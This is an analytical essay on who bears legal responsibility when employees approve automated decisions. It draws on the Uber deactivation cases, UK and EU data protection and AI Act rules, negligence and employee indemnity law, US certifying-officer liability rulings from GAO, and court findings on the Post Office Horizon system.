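The penalties in the Uber dispute fell on the company. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023) reports that an Amsterdam court later ordered Uber to pay the drivers €584,000 for failing to comply, plus €4,000 for each further day. The Dutch data protection authority separately fined Uber nearly €825 million over deactivations that, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions*, involved no human. Uber disputes part of this and maintains that it never automated permanent deactivations, according to Business & Human Rights Resource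 Centre's *Netherlands data protection authority fines Uber EUR825m over automated suspensions and deactivations*.

### The British test since February 2026

After Brexit the UK kept its own version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the UK GDPR. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced its Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. A decision is now solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in taking it. Anyone applying that test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision.

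Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and are not retroactive. Organisations may now automate most significant decisions, with stricter conditions if they use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

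This makes the officer's approval less valuable to her agency. Under the old rule, approval without real review could make the scheme unlawful unless an exception applied. Now the agency could remove her from most overpayment cases and rely on the safeguards. It would still need someone to deal with claimants who ask for a human, but that person would handle far fewer cases, each with the claimant's objection attached, and could more easily find a misread redundancy payment than the officer can now.

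In its draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026, updated 31 March), the ICO, the UK regulator, sets out what it expects of agencies that keep a signer. The reviewer should look at the decision while she can still affect it, have the discretion and authority to alter it, understand the system's logic and limits, and take the relevant data into account. Spot checks are not enough, because the decisions nobody checks would have no human involvement. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as involvement. The organisation should also record how the human took part, and a note such as "approved, 10.42" would be a thin record of that.

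Most of this corresponds to the tests of information, authority and an available "no". The draft doesn't specify how long a reviewer needs for each case, or protect her from the consequences of saying no. An agency whose officers lose their contracts for returning cases might satisfy every item on paper, although the list is not exhaustive and the regulator could look further. LOTI says that review should be timely. Artzt and deVadoss go further in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans*, arguing that oversight is meaningful only if the responsible person has the information, authority and time to stop or correct an action before it does harm.

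Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment the ICO is watching*, a law firm's note, expected the final guidance later in 2026, with a statutory code to follow. Ministers can also, with Parliament's approval, make regulations declaring whether particular kinds of case have meaningful human involvement. *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), the equivalent law for police and other law enforcement bodies, gives them the same power. Such a regulation could settle whether the officer's involvement counts as meaningful without anyone examining her queue. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently.

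### Overseers and deployers under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider, the company that supplies a high-risk system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As Bauer summarises the article, the overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, guard against automation bias and interpret its output correctly. She must also be able to reject or reverse an output and halt the system. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

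High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring, and decisions by public authorities to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. The officer's program might still fall outside the Act, because her claimant's false debt came from a rule written by people, and the Act does not cover software that only executes such rules.

Article 14 describes what an overseer must be able to do, but the duties belong to the provider and the deployer, so an employee who misses an error does not herself breach the article. Saying that companies must enable the overseer to safeguard people is closer to the text than Chiodo and colleagues' claim that the AI Act and the GDPR place safeguarding duties on the human. A self-employed recruiter who uses a high-risk tool in her business, however, is herself the deployer and owes all the deployer's duties.

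These requirements do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed above, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, they will now start on 2 August 2028.

The European Commission has also drafted guidelines on which systems are high-risk, and its consultation on them ran until 23 June 2026. Bauer reports that the draft would not let a company take a system out of the high-risk class by adding a person who cannot in fact overturn its output. He notes that this standard would be difficult to enforce, because a regulator can see that a company assigned and trained someone but can't easily see whether that person could overrule the system. Bauer concludes that until late 2027, contracts will decide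 whether human fallback is real, if anything does. This conclusion gives too little weight to data protection law, since the Amsterdam court has already looked beyond Uber's written procedures when applying Article 22.

### Who compensates the victim

Under the GDPR, a person who suffers damage can claim compensation from the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. In the benefits case, the controller is the agency. In 2024 the Court of Justice held that juris, a German legal database company, could not escape liability just by blaming an employee for ignoring its instructions.

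If the claimant sued in negligence instead, she would struggle in England against either the agency or the officer. English courts are reluctant to make public bodies pay for purely financial losses from administrative mistakes. In 2007 the Court of Appeal held that the Child Support Agency owed no duty of care to families whose maintenance it had mishandled. A court is therefore unlikely to order the officer to pay the £1,840. Clinicians face a greater risk of liability because injured patients have a well-established claim.

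Vicarious liability lets a victim with a claim collect from the employer, but only if the employee committed a wrong. Petrin (2026), in *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, explains that in the UK and Canada a company's liability traditionally depends on a wrong by a person. That person may be a senior official who counts as the company's "directing mind" or a lower-level employee for whom it is vicariously liable. If the victim can't establish a human wrong, the claim against the company fails. The victim's lawyer therefore has a reason to prove that the signer was careless, even when seeking money only from the company.

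Petrin would prefer courts to ask whether the enterprise as a whole met an objective standard of care, and he points to American cases that combine the acts or knowledge of several employees. English courts can already do some of this. In 2018 the UK Supreme Court ruled against an NHS trust whose emergency department receptionist had given a man with a head injury a misleading waiting time. He went home, and his condition became much worse. The court treated the duty not to give misleading information as the trust's own. A patient could similarly argue that a hospital was negligent in giving its radiologists a minute per scan, without having to prove that any of them was careless.

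### Recovering the money from the employee

English law in principle allows an employer that has compensated a victim to recover the money from the signer. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), a lorry driver had reversed into his father, who worked for the same company. The company's insurer paid the father and then sued the son in the company's name. The House of Lords ruled by three votes to two that the son had to repay the money, because he had broken an implied promise to his employer to take care. The result was so unpopular that insurers agreed not to bring such claims unless there was collusion or wilful misconduct. Their agreement isn't law, and it doesn't bind a public body that insures itself.

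A signer can reply that her employer was also at fault. In 1952 the Court of Appeal stopped a hospital board from passing all the damages on to an inexperienced doctor after a patient died under anaesthetic, because the board was partly to blame for how it had used her. A 1978 statute now lets courts divide a loss according to each party's responsibility. An agency might argue that the officer signed her approvals knowing that roughly eight a day were wrong. She could answer that the agency also knew this and had set the quota.

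Some countries protect employees more directly. Under the Dutch Civil Code, an employee does not have to reimburse her employer for damage she causes in the course of her work unless she acted intentionally or with conscious recklessness. Under German case law, an employee pays nothing for slight negligence, a share for ordinary negligence, and usually everything for gross negligence or intent. Neither rule is specific to automated decisions, but both would cover most hurried signers. The NHS offers similar protection through policy. Its bodies have undertaken to pay the costs of clinical negligence without recovering them from staff.

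### Clinicians and lawyers who sign

For a doctor whose employer pays the damages, the finding of negligence may matter more than the money. English courts ask whether a responsible body of doctors would have acted as the doctor did, and whether their opinion stands up to logical analysis. In *Wilsher*, a 1986 case, a junior doctor had put a monitoring catheter into a premature baby's vein instead of an artery. The readings were misleading, and the baby received too much oxygen. The Court of Appeal held that the standard of care depends on the post and that inexperience does not lower it. The junior doctor was not negligent, because he had asked a more senior colleague to check his work. The colleague missed the mistake and was found negligent. The House of Lords later ordered a new trial on whether the oxygen had caused the baby's blindness.

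A clinician who doubts an automated output may therefore protect herself by passing it to someone senior, if the hospital has provided anyone. One of the judges in *Wilsher* also said that when an emergency forces a person to do too many things at once, courts should be slow to call a single mistake negligent. It is less clear that a signer could rely on this when the pressure comes from a daily quota, because a court might say she had months to object. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, expects them to raise concerns when poor systems or resources put patients at risk. A doctor who silently signs everything may have breached that duty even if she could not have examined the outputs.

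Lawyers get less sympathy, since they can nearly always decline to file a document. In June 2025 the English High Court ruled on two cases where lawyers had relied on authorities that did not exist. In one, 18 of the 45 citations were fictitious, and the solicitor had relied on research his client had done with AI. The court held that lawyers must check such research against authoritative sources, even when someone else did it, and referred the lawyers to their regulators. It decided against contempt proceedings for a very junior barrister, partly because questions remained about the people who had trained and supervised her. It also called on those who run law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical measures.

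### Discipline at work

Most employed signers are more likely to answer to a manager than to a court. Canadian HR Reporter's *‘It was the AI, not me’* (2026) describes an IBM survey of 8,800 employees and 1,500 chief human resources officers. In it, 43% of the employees said they take the blame when AI goes wrong, and 41% of the HR officers believed many employees may not feel safe challenging or overriding AI outputs. The survey measures how people feel about blame, not how many received a formal warning or deserved one.

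Vanessa Lapointe, a Canadian lawyer whom the magazine interviewed, warns against equating blame with unfair discipline. She regards AI as an ordinary work tool. If an employee had training, knew the policy and passed on a false output without reviewing it, her employer can fairly discipline her. Discipline is harder to justify if she followed the policy, used her judgement, double-checked and still missed the mistake. This distinction is sensible as long as employees can follow the policy. If the officer's agency requires staff to review each case but sets a quota that makes this impossible, every officer breaks the rule or misses the quota every day.

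A British employment tribunal hearing an unfair dismissal claim could take the quota into account, because it asks whether the employer investigated properly and acted reasonably in dismissing the employee for her conduct. If the investigator never asked how long she had for each case, the employer would be open to criticism. But the tribunal can't simply substitute its own view for the employer's. Most employees also need two years' service before they can claim, a period that falls to six months in January 2027.

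British law protects signers who complain better than signers who refuse. From her first day in the job, an employee is protected against dismissal for telling her employer that it is breaking a legal obligation, if she reasonably believes that this is true and that reporting it is in the public interest. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of the Act. Neither law gives the officer a general right to refuse to sign the letters.

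The IBM survey suggests that employers can make refusal safer without any change in the law. Where the head of HR shared responsibility for deciding which decisions stay with humans, 76% of employees felt safe questioning or overriding AI recommendations, compared with 43% where HR only gave advice. Companies that give HR this role may also treat their staff better in other ways, so HR's role may not explain the whole difference.

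### Claims against the maker

The new Product Liability Directive gives some victims a way to sue the manufacturer instead. EU countries must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for harm caused by a defect, even without proof of fault. As Bauer explains, it also gives claimants access to evidence and allows courts to presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

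The directive covers death, personal injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial loss, so a patient could sue under it over a faulty diagnostic tool, but the benefits claimant could not sue over her false debt. The manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes the patient by pointing to the radiologist who approved the output. After paying the patient, it may seek a contribution from the radiologist or her hospital if national law allows one.

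The Commission had proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and Bauer reports there is no successor.

Signers lost little by this. The preamble excluded harm that followed from a human assessment where the AI had only supplied information or advice, because the Commission thought a court could trace such harm to the human without special help. An approval like the officer's might therefore have put the claim outside the directive and back under ordinary fault law, with her as an obvious defendant. The exclusion presupposed that a human had made an assessment, which is the point in dispute when a review lasts 63 seconds.

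### Senior managers in British finance

The UK's senior managers regime, which began with banks in 2016, attaches personal liability to people with power in the organisation. Each senior manager has a written statement of her responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in an area she manages, the regulator can hold her responsible by proving that she failed to take the steps a person in her position could reasonably be expected to take.

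In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, fined Carlos Abarca £81,620. He had been chief information officer at TSB when the bank moved to a new computer platform in 2018 and many customers lost access to their accounts. The regulator found that he had not made sure TSB obtained enough assurance that its supplier was ready. Like a signer, Abarca had relied on what others had produced, but he was senior enough to demand better evidence and object before the bank went ahead.

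An ordinary loan approver is not a senior manager, but most bank staff must follow basic conduct rules. Under the handbook of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the other main regulator, a person breaches these rules only if she is personally culpable, meaning she acted deliberately or fell below a standard that was reasonable in all the circumstances. A signer given more cases than she could properly review could argue that her workload was one of those circumstances.

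The regime has no separate test for AI, and the FCA said in 2025 that it would rely on its existing rules. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year, including on how much assurance it expects senior managers to have about the AI their firms use. This will also affect signers, because a senior manager who can show reasonable steps by pointing to the employee who approves each output has a reason to appoint more signers. She would have a reason to look at their quotas if she also had to show that they have time to refuse.

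### What a finding of empty review does for the signer

If the benefits claimant persuades a court that the officer's approval was not meaningful, she may get an explanation, a fresh decision and perhaps compensation. But nothing in Article 22, or in the British rules that replaced it, stops the agency from then disciplining the officer.

The officer could use the judgment in her defence, since an approval that had no real influence on the debt is a weak basis for blaming her. The agency could also use it against her, because its manual told her to check the wage records and a court has now found no sign that anyone did. Uber's staff in Kraków had similar instructions. Deciding between these arguments requires finding out why the review was empty, and a data protection case may end without doing so. Uber lost because it proved too little about its reviewers, so the court made no findings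 about their workload that they could have used later.

The signer might be worse off if the agency won. To defend the scheme, the agency would have to argue that she had the authority, training and information to change the result. If the court agreed, it would in effect be finding that she could have refused.

Few of the rules deal expressly with the signer's position. One that does is a United States rule that can relieve officials of liability for government payments they certify. The table shows how the rules treat an employed signer.

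| Rule | Who owes the duty or pays | Treatment of an employed signer |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 and UK Articles 22A to 22D | The organisation that controls the data | Silent on blame and discipline |
| AI Act, Articles 14, 26 and 87 | The provider and the deployer | Entitles her to training, authority and support, and protects her if she reports a breach; silent on her liability |
| Product Liability Directive | The manufacturer and others in the supply chain | Does not make her liable; leaves claims for contribution to national law |
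| English negligence law | The employer, usually through the employee's fault | No express protection, but a court may divide the loss |
| Dutch Civil Code | The employer | Expressly protects her unless she acted intentionally or with conscious recklessness |
| UK whistleblowing law | The employer | Expressly protects a qualifying complaint, but gives no general right to refuse |
| FCA conduct rules | The individual | Liable only if personally culpable |

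## Rulings on US payment officers who certify what computers calculate

In the United States, a certifying officer must approve a federal payment before the government sends the money. Section 3528 of title 31 of the U.S. Code, *Responsibilities and relief from liability of certifying officials*, makes her responsible for the facts on the voucher (the document that requests payment), the arithmetic and the legality of the payment. She must personally repay the full amount of any payment that the law prohibits, or that is incorrect because her certificate was inaccurate. The liability is strict, so how careful she was matters only if she asks to be released from it.

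### When officers could read the vouchers

Congress first made officials personally accountable for public money in 1789. *Assuring Accurate and Legal Payments*, a study from about 1980 by the Joint Financial Management Improvement Program, which four central agencies ran jointly, gives some reasons why the early laws were so strict. Officials dealt mostly in cash, and banks were unreliable. Many employees also had political patrons who protected them from dismissal, but the law could still make those employees personally liable to the Treasury.

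The certifying officer's job dates from 1933, when an executive order moved most civilian payments to the Treasury and made staff in the spending agencies accountable for what they certified. The order left it unclear who was responsible for what. In 1940 the Comptroller General, head of Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), recommended placing liability on the officials best placed to know the facts. Congress did so in 1941.

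This was reasonable at the time. Clerks prepared vouchers by hand and compared them with contracts and delivery records, and the certifying officer supervised the clerks. She could send for the papers if she doubted a bill, or ask the Comptroller General for a ruling before she signed if she was unsure of the law.

### What the auditors found in the 1970s

GAO's *Improvements Needed In Managing Automated Decisionmaking By Computers Throughout The Federal Government* (1976) surveyed 15 agencies by questionnaire and gathered details of 128 computer applications. Each year these applications took more than 1.7 billion actions that nobody reviewed, including payments and payment authorisations worth $26 billion, excluding payroll. In 35 of the applications, nobody reviewed any action before it took effect. In another 42, people reviewed at most a tenth of the actions, usually exceptions such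 as large purchases. Some agencies' own audits had traced tens of millions of dollars a year in overpayments and unnecessary costs to faulty programs and bad data. Several agencies reported only representative examples, so the totals understate how much the government had automated.

GAO's *New Methods Needed for Checking Payments Made by Computers* (1977) addressed payments that officers certified without review. Federal agencies were paying out $700 billion a year. The law still required an officer to certify payments, but the people responsible for approving them often had no way to examine the documents that had once shown a payment to be proper.

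Staff of the Joint Financial Management Improvement Program then studied 36 payment systems in 16 departments and agencies. In one, a clerk at grade GS-4, near the bottom of the federal pay scale, certified 1.2 million payments a month worth $350 million. The clerk compared the totals on a detailed list and a summary list and signed if they agreed. Looking at each payment for one second would have taken 333 hours, or about two months of full-time work. If one payment in a thousand had been wrong, at the average value of $292, the clerk could have owed about $350,000 for a single month. The clerk did not know that certifying the totals created any personal liability.

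Other officers told the staff that they spent 15 minutes or half an hour a day on certification. The source documents were often in distant field offices, and the officers had little authority over the computer centre and none over the data it received. The staff concluded that in most cases the officers were "powerless to question payments". These officers failed the tests of information, time and authority. At one agency with a very large system, nobody could have explained in detail how it worked, because programmers had kept changing it without recording the changes.

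### Relying on the system instead of checking each payment

The staff proposed giving officers evidence about the whole system, since they could not examine individual payments. Each payment system would have an assurance plan, which would work in seven steps:

1. The head of the agency appoints a System Assurance Officer, usually someone with the skills of a financial controller, who can take problems directly to the top.
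2. That officer divides the system into areas, such as design, data entry and processing, and the plan names the manager responsible for each.
3. Staff test the controls before the system starts and whenever someone changes a program. They also keep the source documents and a trail that lets a reviewer follow any payment from beginning to end.
4. Each manager confirms at least once a year, and after any major change, that her area works properly, or reports what is wrong with it.
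5. Auditors or other people who don't run the system periodically review all of it, including the manual work in field offices.
6. The System Assurance Officer uses these confirmations and reviews to tell certifying officers whether they can rely on the system.
7. If that assurance doesn't arrive, the certifying officers stop signing. The System Assurance Officer takes over urgent payments, such as pensions, while the agency corrects the fault and recovers money paid in error.

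The last step would help a signer who can't realistically refuse. A junior officer could withhold her signature without first finding a bad payment, and signing would pass to someone with the power to get the system repaired.

Under the plan, managers who neglected their areas could be reprimanded, demoted or dismissed, but only certifying officers and their military counterparts would have to repay money. The staff called it "unrealistic" to hold those officers alone accountable, yet they did not change who was financially liable. Most agencies they consulted also wanted to keep that liability, provided it extended only as far as officers could rely on the system and check the data in front of them.

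GAO (1989) considered software that would correct postal codes on government cheques but occasionally send one to the wrong address. The Treasury's disbursing officers, who issue the payments that others certify, feared that they would have to cover the losses. GAO repeated three criteria from its 1977 report: evidence of accuracy should concern the system and not each transaction, officers should receive information showing that the system works, and someone should review the system at least once a year. The Treasury also asked whether it could shield its officers through an agreement with the agencies it served. GAO said such an agreement would be void because Congress had fixed the liability by statute.

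### Relief for a payment to the wrong company

The U.S. Code gives two grounds for relieving an officer of liability after a loss. She may qualify if she relied on official records and could not have discovered the correct information "by reasonable diligence and inquiry". Otherwise, she must show that the government took on the obligation in good faith and received value for its money, and that no law specifically prohibited the payment. Even then, the Comptroller General "may" relieve her but doesn't have to. He can refuse if the head of her agency has not tried hard enough to recover the money from the recipient, an effort she may have no control over.

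GAO's *Comments on NSF Employee's Indebtedness Waiver* (1994) shows how the first ground works. In December 1990 the National Science Foundation awarded a contract to the Aerospace Corporation. A program officer wrote down the code for a different contractor, the Aerospace Research Corporation, and that code went into the payment system. When the work was finished, a voucher examiner entered the contract number and the amount. The system looked up the payee from the code and put the wrong company on a magnetic payment tape. The certifying officer checked that the amount on the tape matched the voucher and that funds were available, then certified the payment of $115,691.

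The Foundation discovered the mistake in November 1991, when the Aerospace Corporation called to ask where its money was. The Foundation paid Aerospace and demanded the first payment back from the company that had received it by mistake, but that company filed for bankruptcy. Under the statute, the certifying officer was liable for the debt, although the program officer had made the mistake.

GAO relieved him of liability in March 1994, more than two years after the mistake came to light. He processed between 3,000 and 4,000 payments a month, and GAO thought it would be an "undue burden" to make him examine the supporting papers for each one. The Foundation's procedures let him rely on the system and the staff who entered the data, and he had no reason to suspect a problem. GAO's recently revised fiscal manual (GAO 1993) also allowed this kind of reliance.

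GAO did not require the certifying officer to show that checking was impossible. In a month of 168 working hours, he would have had between two and a half and three and a half minutes for each payment if he did nothing else. The voucher arrived with the tape, so comparing the two company names might have exposed the error in seconds, but GAO accepted that his agency had not assigned anyone to do this. The Foundation later required the voucher examiner to compare the name and address on the voucher with those in the system. The examiner was better placed to make this check because the contract file was already open at that stage.

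### Asking for protection in advance

Officers can also raise doubts about a system before it is used for payments. In GAO's *Transportation Security Administration's Proposed Time and Attendance System* (2002), four certifying officers asked about a system that would record airport screeners' hours when they swiped their identity cards. The officers worried that one senior official would approve as many as 1,000 time records for people the official did not supervise. They also asked whether they would get relief from liability if relying on the system led to an improper payment.

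GAO answered that the screeners' immediate supervisors, who could see who was at work, would approve the hours. The senior official would only confirm that the data had arrived intact, and could rely on the system's controls for the rest. But GAO had discussed the design with the agency but had not audited the system, and it did not promise relief. It told the agency to test the system, define the supervisors' duties and assure the certifying officers that the system worked, which would "better support" a later request for relief. The officers' managers would have to take these steps.

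Statistical sampling gives officers stronger protection. If an agency adopts an authorised sampling plan and an officer relies on it in good faith, she is not liable for errors in vouchers outside the sample, as long as the agency tries to recover the money. GAO's manual allowed this for vouchers of up to $2,500, and agencies could ask for a higher ceiling.

Sampling is worthwhile if the cost of examining the sample, plus the losses from errors in the remaining vouchers, is less than the cost of examining every voucher. Suppose an agency has 10,000 vouchers and each costs $5 to examine, for a total of $50,000. Examining a sample of 1,000 costs $5,000 and leaves 9,000 unexamined. If 1% of those contain an overpayment averaging $100, the loss is $9,000, and sampling costs $14,000 in total. If the average overpayment is $1,000, the loss rises to $90,000, and the agency should examine every voucher.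 Assuming that an examination catches every error, the two methods cost the same when the expected loss per unexamined voucher is $5. A dollar limit on the vouchers that can be sampled makes sense because errors in large vouchers tend to cost more.

GAO's *Payment Processing* (2003) describes a request by the Defense Department's finance service to raise the ceiling for checking contract payments by sample from $2,500 to $500,000. The service handled about 78,000 vouchers a month, worth $7.2 billion. GAO's manual required a full examination before payment for the roughly 55,000 that exceeded $2,500, but the service's independent review team, with the equivalent of 6.5 full-time staff, examined about 1,500 of them. Under the new plan, the team would examine every manually prepared voucher of $500,000 or more and a sample of the rest, which would raise the share of the money it covered from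 6.5% to over 53%.

GAO refused. The service had found errors in 13.4% of the vouchers it reviewed but could not explain how it had chosen them, so nobody could use that figure to estimate losses across the rest. The threshold also seemed to depend on how many reviewers the service had, when it should have depended on how much risk was acceptable. GAO warned that officers who relied on the plan would risk personal liability.

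These objections were sound, but the officers lost a chance of protection because their department had written a poor plan, and they still lacked the staff to review the other 53,500 large vouchers. The department could submit a better plan whenever it liked, but its officers kept certifying payments every month in the meantime.

### Relief refused over $402.81

GAO's *Mr. Jeffrey Elmore* (2007) concerned a certifying officer at a Defense Department agency who approved bills for a government purchase card. An audit found four improper charges: two restaurant lunches totaling $360, disposable coffee cups for $22.81 and a university's $20 late fee. GAO declined to relieve him of liability for any of them.

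Elmore could see each charge, and no computer had calculated these payments. The local rules prohibited buying food with the card. He knew that buying coffee cups was improper because he had already needed to seek relief for two earlier purchases of them. The late fee had no supporting documents, which should have prompted him to ask about it. He said officials had orally approved the lunches and the cups, but the officials he named denied it. GAO's test was what each man could reasonably have noticed, so the National Science Foundation's officer owed nothing, although he had certified an error nearly 300 times as large.

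The decision is weaker on whether Elmore had the authority to refuse. GAO called the power to question and refuse payments a "critical tool" for certifying officers. But under his agency's regulations, officers in his position were not to dispute improper charges if the bank was entitled to payment, and the government's contract with the bank made the government liable even for unauthorised purchases. GAO acknowledged that the rules, read literally, suggested he should certify such charges. It rejected that reading because the statute made him responsible for the legality of payments, a responsibility he could not carry out without the power to question charges.

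Under this reasoning, officers must have the power to refuse because they are liable. That may be a correct reading of the statute, but it is little evidence of what would have happened if Elmore had returned the bill. His earlier warning about the cups makes him an unsympathetic test case. An officer who followed the same regulations without a warning would have a much better complaint.

### Who grants relief now

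The statute still names the Comptroller General as the person who can grant relief, but the executive branch has rejected that arrangement since 1991. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Comptroller General's Authority to Relieve Disbursing and Certifying Officials From Liability* (1991) that it was unconstitutional, because the Comptroller General is an agent of Congress and granting relief would take away the executive's right to decide whether to sue the official. Some agencies continued to apply to GAO, as the 1994 and 2007 decisions show.

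The U.S. Treasury's *Relief from Liability*, a training guide for certifying officers, says that the Comptroller General no longer grants relief and that officers must use their own organisation's procedure. The Commerce Department (2019), for example, has written rules for handling requests for relief. Officers remain automatically liable. The government has three years to settle an officer's accounts, after which it may be unable to collect from her.

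An officer who doubts that a payment is legal can get some protection before she signs. The Office of Legal Counsel recommended that the Justice Department promise not to sue an official whose general counsel had advised that the payment was lawful, and the Treasury's guide advises officers to seek such opinions. A written opinion might have spared Elmore the dispute over his lunches, but it would not have helped the officer at the National Science Foundation, because he had no legal doubts to raise.

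### The officer's burden

Few rules for signers so openly treat workload as a reason to excuse them. The relief standard is also roughly right, because it depends on whether the officer could have known. But she owes the money unless she can make the case for relief, often to the employer that chose the system and set her workload. The agency holds the evidence she needs, such as test results and audit reports. If it never tested the system, that failure could count against her, because she may find it harder to show that her reliance was reasonable. In 1994, however, GAO relieved the officer even though his agency had no procedure for catching wrong codes. Requiring the agency to prove the officer's fault would remove the problem, and designers of new sign-off systems could combine that rule with an assurance plan.

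Supporters of liability can point to officers who still worked with paper, who the Joint Financial Management Improvement Program said were more aware of their responsibilities. For them, the threat of having to pay provided "a degree of control". Officers in automated systems had almost no formal training, and at two agencies they did not know what their responsibilities were. Fear of repayment seems to have had the most effect on officers who could still check some of what they certified. The rulings don't show how many officers ever repaid money, so the threat may have been largely theoretical for those who couldn't.

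The liability also protects only the government's money. An officer who certifies a pension that nobody is entitled to may have to repay it, but section 3528 does not make her compensate a pensioner whose correct payment she delays. The liability therefore gives her a reason to refuse when she is in doubt. The benefits officer, by contrast, has a quota that encourages her to sign, and the claimant bears the loss from her mistakes.

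## Court findings on the Post Office's Horizon accounts

Subpostmasters in the United Kingdom carried a liability much like that of the American certifying officers, but they had no Comptroller General to ask for relief. They are self-employed and run post office branches, often inside their own shops. Post Office Ltd, a state-owned company with more than 11,000 branches, owns the cash and stamps they hold and pays them according to how much business they do. Many bought premises to take up the appointment, and some lived above the shop.

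Between 1999 and early 2002 the Post Office installed an accounting system called Horizon in every branch. ICL, which Fujitsu later took over, had developed it. Horizon recorded each sale, deposit and withdrawal and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should have left, but made no judgements about people. The subpostmaster had to approve its figures at the end of every trading period, and the Post Office then treated them as the subpostmaster's own account of the money.

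If a branch held less than Horizon's figure, the Post Office demanded the difference from the subpostmaster. Sometimes she did owe it. One manager who interviewed applicants used to give the example of a subpostmaster who types £900 when a customer pays in £90, and is £810 short when she counts the cash. The contract in use from about 1994 made her liable for losses caused by her own "negligence, carelessness or error". A new contract in 2011 made her liable for almost any loss, whether or not it was her fault. *Judgment (No.3) "Common Issues"* (Fraser, 2019), the first main ruling in a claim that about 550 people brought against the Post Office, found that the company had ignored this difference in practice and sent demands under the older contract as if fault didn't matter.

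### Closing a trading period

A trading period lasted a week at first and later four or five weeks. To close it, the subpostmaster went through these steps at the Horizon terminal:

1. She dealt with any "transaction corrections". These were changes that the Post Office made to her records, for example because the National Lottery's figures differed from hers. She could not close the period while any were outstanding.
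2. She counted the cash and stock and entered the totals. Horizon compared them with its own figures and showed any shortfall.
3. She chose how to clear the shortfall. She could pay in cash, pay by cheque or "settle centrally", which moved the amount to her account with the Post Office. She reached this last option through a function labelled "accept now". No button let her dispute the amount.
4. She confirmed that the branch held the cash and stock shown in the accounts, and completed a Branch Trading Statement, which she signed and kept at the branch.
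5. Horizon "rolled over" into the next period. It would not do this until she had declared the statement complete, and without a new period she could not trade the next day.

For much of the trial, the Post Office maintained that "settle centrally" was how a subpostmaster disputed an amount. Its own documents contradicted this, including a 2008 internal review which recorded that settling centrally "signifies acceptance of debt liability". In the third week, Angela Van Den Bogerd, the Post Office's most senior witness, confirmed that the company would start recovering the money unless someone intervened. The subpostmaster's only gain over paying on the spot was more time to pay.

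The 2008 review also recorded a complaint from the subpostmasters' federation that its members had to accept debts they disagreed with. The Post Office's lawyers warned that a court would probably think it unreasonable to make someone accept a correction on the day it arrived. The review rejected the idea of adding a dispute button, calling it a "delaying mechanism" that would make staff supply their evidence again.

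Following some of the instructions created a shortfall. A training sheet from 2006 dealt with a branch where Horizon showed 225 first-class stamps and the subpostmaster could find only 221. She was to record a sale of four stamps, although nobody had bought any. The stock then matched, but the cash was short by the price of four stamps, and she owed the difference. The same would happen if the Post Office had delivered four stamps too few. Van Den Bogerd accepted in court that these were fake transactions. The sums were small, but the Post Office was training people to enter false sales so that their accounts would balance, and it later prosecuted some of them for false accounting.

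### What a subpostmaster could check

The judge accepted evidence from Alan Bates and Pamela Stubbs, two of the six lead claimants, that subpostmasters could investigate discrepancies themselves under the earlier paper system, which both had used. With Horizon, a data centre processed and stored the transactions, and subpostmasters could print only limited reports, and only for 42 days, later 60. In 2000 Bates, who had worked in IT, tried to trace his first unexplained shortfall, of £1,041. He concluded that nobody in a branch had the information to do it. The Post Office eventually wrote off the shortfall without explaining its cause.

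Stubbs's accounts had balanced almost perfectly every week before Horizon was installed. In November 2000 a Post Office manager told a colleague that her system had restarted 25 times in one day and that her problems had begun with the installation. He wrote, "It is Horizon related." By then she had paid some of the sums she disputed.

Even a careful signer could have done little about one Horizon fault. Notes of a meeting between Post Office and Fujitsu staff describe a bug that affected about 40 branches and involved about £20,000. If a subpostmaster cancelled the closing of a period and carried on in the same session, the discrepancy disappeared from her screen but remained in the Post Office's central accounts. Horizon gave no warning, so she would sign the statement believing the branch had balanced. The Post Office had not told the branches about it, and the notes list as one risk that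 the bug could give them "ammunition to blame Horizon for future discrepancies".

The Post Office could prevent some errors that its subpostmasters could not. Lottery terminals were not connected to Horizon, so branches typed in their lottery sales by hand and made many mistakes. In about 2012 the Post Office began sending branches the lottery company's figures to accept, which Van Den Bogerd said made a massive difference. The yearly value of all transaction corrections fell from £22.8 million in 2007 to less than £1 million in 2012, but the change can't account for most of that fall because the value had already dropped to £4.5 million by 2011.

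Fujitsu held more detailed records and supplied some to the Post Office without extra charge. A 2013 internal paper put the cost of a request at £450. When a case needed these records, a staff member wrote that the Post Office did not give Horizon logs to subpostmasters because only an expert could understand them. Even one of the Post Office's auditors could not get the documents he wanted when he tried to explain a shortfall at another branch.

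### Disputes phoned to the helpline

A subpostmaster who disagreed with a figure was supposed to ring the helpline. The lead claimants found it hard to get through. Some operators suggested ways of making Horizon roll over to the next accounting period, which did not resolve the disputed amount. Stubbs rang many times about one shortfall, thinking she was disputing it, before an operator asked whether she wanted to report it as "a dispute".

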